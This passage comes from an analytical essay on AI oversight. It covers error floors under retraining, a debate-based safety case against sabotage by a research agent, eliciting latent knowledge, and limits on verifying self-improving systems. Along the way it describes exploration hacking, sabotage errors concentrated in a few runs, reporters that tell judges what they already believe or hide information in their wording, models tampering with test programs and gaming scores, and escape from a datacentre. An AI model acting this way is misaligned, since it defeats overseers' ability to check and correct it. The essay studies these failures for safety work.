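The added term is the cost of the error floor, and it grows in proportion to T. If ε is 0.1% and a mistake costs at most $10, the errors that retraining never removes cost up to $10,000 over a million decisions. Many companies could budget for that. If a mistake can cost $10 million, the same floor costs up to $10 billion.

Even a very low error floor may be too high when errors cause irreversible harm. At a 0.1% error rate, a million actions would contain about 1,000 errors. If errors are independent, the model would need an error rate of about one in 100 million to have a 99% chance of making none in those million actions. By the 3/n rule for audits, experts would have to check 300 million answers without finding a mistake to confirm a rate that low.

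The average error rate also doesn't show where the errors fall. Suppose 100 of the million actions could do irreversible harm. If errors are spread evenly at a rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one among those 100 is about 10%. But a model that got all 100 wrong and everything else right would have an error rate of only 0.01%.

Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which people understand. Retraining corrects a mistake only if the judge rejects it, so errors the judge misses can accumulate even when each would have been easy to repair. The experiments with faulty judges therefore count against a comment below Christiano's post, which argues that existing techniques have more or less solved the low-stakes problem.

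### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that developers can use a system safely in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an agent that does AI research inside an AI company. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. They examine in detail the danger of sabotage, such as false results. To prevent it, the developers train the agent through debate.

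The argument needs four things to be true:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play, so neither could earn much more reward by behaving differently.
2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a limit, ε, while the agent is in use, because training continues.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause unacceptable harm.

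The claim about best play depends on exploration, because training can reinforce only what a model tries. A debater might deliberately avoid a winning strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The debater's performance would level off as if it had nothing left to learn. One proposed test is to keep one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, and they call this a major gap.

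The judge matters most for the claim that good play means few wrong answers. In the sketch, the judge is a model that imitates people, so it can have their systematic errors as well as its own. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, which is consistent with the mathematics for a judge with J above zero. Systematic errors have to be rare, but it is unclear how rare. Developers could measure them in mathematics, where the right answers are known, but the results might not apply to other subjects.

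An error floor threatens this claim, and thorough training makes the threat worse because debaters close to their best play have had ample opportunity to find the judge's blind spot. In the earlier example of a fixed blind spot, filtering left an error rate of 15.6% after one round but 100% in the limit. A safety case that assumes complete training has to use the limiting rate. Debate may shrink the blind spot, but the safety case still has to account for whatever remains.

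Continued training has the same weakness. The developers would hold a debate on every action and retrain the agent at regular intervals, but this corrects new errors only if the judge rejects them. They would also debate the finished paper several times and use it only if it passed every time. A false paper with a 25% chance of passing each debate has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing ten, but a paper whose flaw lies in the blind spot passes them all. Over ten debates, a judge with s = 0.90 would also reject 65% of sound papers at least once.

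Whether the remaining errors can cause unacceptable harm depends on how they are distributed across runs. Suppose sabotage takes 30 bad actions in one run, the agent takes 10,000 actions per run, and ε is 0.1%. The agent then averages 10 bad actions per run, and if errors are independent, fewer than one run in a million would have at least 30. But an agent that errs on purpose could concentrate its errors. Over 1,000 runs, an error rate of 0.1% allows 10,000 errors, enough for 30 in each of 333 runs. The safety case therefore needs to limit the errors in each run as well as the average. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder to spread sabotage over several runs, but Buhl and colleagues note that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

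They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and that it fails where a few errors can do great harm. They hope to extend it by having possible actions debated before the agent takes one. They also think people may be less likely to overlook severe errors than minor ones. This would help a great deal if true, but they give no evidence for it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for paying less attention than safety-critical industries do to hazards over a system's whole life. Continued training answers part of this criticism, but the sketch leaves two of its three threats, malicious code and the agent's escape from the datacentre, to separate arguments.

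### Answers fitted to the judge's beliefs

Developers could also try to get the model to report what it knows, instead of asking an opponent to expose an error. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is difficult, using the example of an imagined AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted video looks best. In some of these futures, a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera. The video looks fine, although the model must in some sense have represented the tampering to predict what the video would show.

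The developers therefore train a reporter, an additional part of the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well on those cases:

- A direct translator puts what the model has worked out into terms people understand.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

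The translator and the simulator give the same answers wherever people are right. If the diamond has been stolen but the camera still shows it, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 10 wrong because the video is misleading. The translator matches 990 labels and the simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. Removing the 10 wrong labels only makes the two tie. The simulator gains only from mistakes it can predict, just as a student copies only a weak teacher's predictable errors.

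The problem also applies to a judge that accepts or rejects answers. If a model can predict what the judge will believe, then wherever that belief differs from the truth, an answer that matches the belief scores at least as well as a true one. Such a model would also be poor at assisting the judge, because it would tell the judge only what the judge already believed and leave β unchanged.

The main reply is that honest reporting may be easier to learn. The model already represents what happened, so a translator only has to express it, while a simulator also has to reproduce human reasoning. Developers could strengthen this advantage with training penalties that discourage simulation. But if the model represents the world in concepts very different from ours, translation could be the harder task. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes finding a mapping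 between the model's picture of the world and a person's as the core difficulty.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the original problem, offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to each of the main approaches. One approach penalises a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world has barely changed. For example, a thief might put a false picture in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt. Once the switch is too fast for the camera to catch, the simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe", while the translator's stays the same. The penalty should therefore favour the translator. But adding "not" to a sentence changes few letters and reverses the meaning. The model's internal representation may not change smoothly either, in which case the penalty could fall on the translator.

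Another approach penalises reporters that use a lot of the model's internal information. This fails if predicting what a person will believe takes less information than working out what is true. A third approach rewards answers that help another AI system with a task, but a reporter might convey the useful information through its choice of words while giving false answers.

These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method with a plausible failure, however unlikely. For one of the proposals, the Alignment Research Center expected that in practice the trained reporter would translate in some places and imitate in others. Burns and colleagues' student models similarly copied some of their weak teachers' errors and corrected others. A mixture is better than pure imitation, but developers would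 still need to know when the reporter is imitating, and they can't check this in the cases where they most need its help.

### Inability, selection and choice

A human simulator need not intend to deceive anyone, since training may produce it simply because it fits the labels. Undetected errors can therefore look the same but have different causes. Suppose a research agent reports that a program passed a safety test that it failed. The agent and the reviewer may both have misread the results. Another possibility is that training rewarded reassuring reports because reviewers seldom repeat the tests, so the agent now writes such reports out of habit. Or the agent may know that the program failed and report a pass because it expects nobody to check.

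Good evidence shows that some errors come from inability. Goel and colleagues found that models from different developers share many errors, and Davidson and colleagues saw the same in two newer models. A judge can miss these errors even if training never favoured them. They need not cluster on important cases, although they may if those cases tend to be hard.

Experiments also provide strong evidence that training reinforces errors because the judge accepts them. The arithmetic models learned to write "python" because the judge rewarded it, and the models in Wen and colleagues' study became better at misleading people without becoming more accurate. Both can happen without the model knowing that its answers are wrong.

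Evidence that models choose errors they know will pass is harder to obtain. Buhl and colleagues treat this as a real possibility but don't say how likely it is. Some Qwen models tampered with the programs that tested their answers, and the agents that searched for weak-to-strong training methods sometimes exploited their scoring. Both behaviours go beyond an ordinary mistake, but past or expected reward could explain them without any plan to mislead people about important results. To show that an error was deliberate, researchers would need to show that the model could have answered correctly, that it recognised its answer as wrong, and that its behaviour depended on whether it expected to be caught. These experiments did not establish all three, so they neither confirm nor rule out deliberate errors.

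How to lower the error floor depends on where the errors come from. If the model lacks the ability, it needs better information or more training. If training selected the error, training with a judge that rejects it can remove it, provided the model still gives some correct answers. Deliberate errors may be too rare for either remedy to work. If a model would err on purpose in one action in a million and training covers 100,000 actions, there is about a 90% chance that no such error appears during training. Even a perfect judge would then have nothing to reject, and a random audit of a few thousand answers would almost certainly miss the problem too. Christiano therefore treats preventing catastrophes as a separate problem from finding a good training objective.

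### Can a system keep modifying itself safely?

Rare errors can also add up if a system keeps changing itself. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a system that proposes changes to its own parameters, with a judge that accepts or rejects each one. Here β is the probability that the judge accepts an unsafe change, and s the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens sets two requirements:

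- Bounded risk: the values of β, added up over all steps, have a finite total.
- Unbounded improvement: the values of s, added up over all steps, grow without limit.

A judge with a fixed β of 0.25 fails to keep risk bounded, because 0.25 added up forever is infinite. The judge has to become stricter over time, but it then accepts fewer safe changes as well. Scrivens applies a standard inequality,

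s ≤ C × β^h

where C and h are constants and h is between 0 and 1. The theorem shows that if β falls in proportion to 1/n², for example, where n is the step number, then s also falls fast enough for its total to be finite. The system eventually stops improving.

This result requires safe and unsafe changes to overlap in the information the judge uses, so that no group of changes is certainly safe. Their separation must also be limited in a precise statistical sense. The main version assumes that proposals come from the same distributions throughout and that changes vary continuously. Finally, β must fall at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p greater than 1.

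The broad claim depends most on the condition on how fast β falls. Scrivens acknowledges that if β falls more slowly, for example as 1/(n × (ln n)²), its total is still finite and both requirements can hold. Developers can choose how quickly to make the judge stricter, so the theorem does not show that bounded risk and unbounded improvement are always incompatible.

Even so, the cost of strictness can be very high over a finite number of steps. If the judge's scores for safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves of equal width, the best possible recognition rate is

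s = Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) + Δ)

where Δ is the distance between the curves in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this formula to judges of different quality.

| Separation Δ | Safe changes accepted per million if β is 1 in a million | Safe changes accepted per million if β is 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 2 |
| 2 | 2,900 | 150 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 4,500 |
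| 4 | 230,000 | 53,000 |

The judge in the running example, with s = 0.90 and β = 0.25, has a separation of about 2. At the level of safety that a million irreversible decisions might require, it could accept only about 150 of every million safe changes. Improving the judge reduces the number of safe changes rejected far more than tolerating slightly more risk does.

Overlap is a realistic assumption for a judge that sees only a summary of a change or a sample of the system's behaviour, but it need not hold for a judge that sees the parameters. Scrivens proposes a verifier that starts from parameters known to be safe by some margin. If moving a given distance in parameter space can change the system's behaviour by only a limited amount, every change below a certain size is safe, and the verifier accepts only those. No unsafe change lies in that region, so the overlap condition fails there.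 The theorem also would not apply to a classifier that learned to accept exactly the same changes. The result is therefore about how well a judge can tell safe changes from unsafe ones, though Scrivens presents it as a limit on classification.

The definitions of risk and improvement also make the theorem less general than it sounds. Its measure of risk doesn't account for how often the system proposes unsafe changes. If unsafe proposals become rarer quickly enough, a fixed judge can keep the total number it accepts bounded. For example, suppose the system makes one proposal per round and the share of unsafe proposals falls as q does in the running example with random errors. A judge with β = 0.25 would then accept, on average, only about 0.16 unsafe changes in total over an unlimited number of rounds. This is optimistic, since a more capable system might propose unsafe changes that are harder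 to recognise. The theorem also measures improvement by the number of safe changes accepted, however little each one achieves.

Scrivens' experiments support the theorem less than their scale suggests. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), all 18 classifiers failed to meet the two requirements on a small simulated robot controller. Most did not become stricter over time, so their total risk would have grown without limit no matter how accurate they were. One that Scrivens regularly retrained ended up rejecting everything.

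The verifier accepted all 500 changes in its own test, but these were about 30 times smaller than the changes the classifiers had to judge. A directed search within the safe region improved the controller's performance by about 3%. The system can move beyond that region by repeating the safety test at its edge and starting again from there. In a test with a 7.6-billion-parameter language model, the size of the safe region was estimated rather than proven, and a change counted as safe if the model passed checks on a limited set of prompts. A stricter set caught 20 violations that a simpler one had missed. The verifier can guarantee at most that a change is too small to undo what the safety test established, so it can't make up for anything that test misses.
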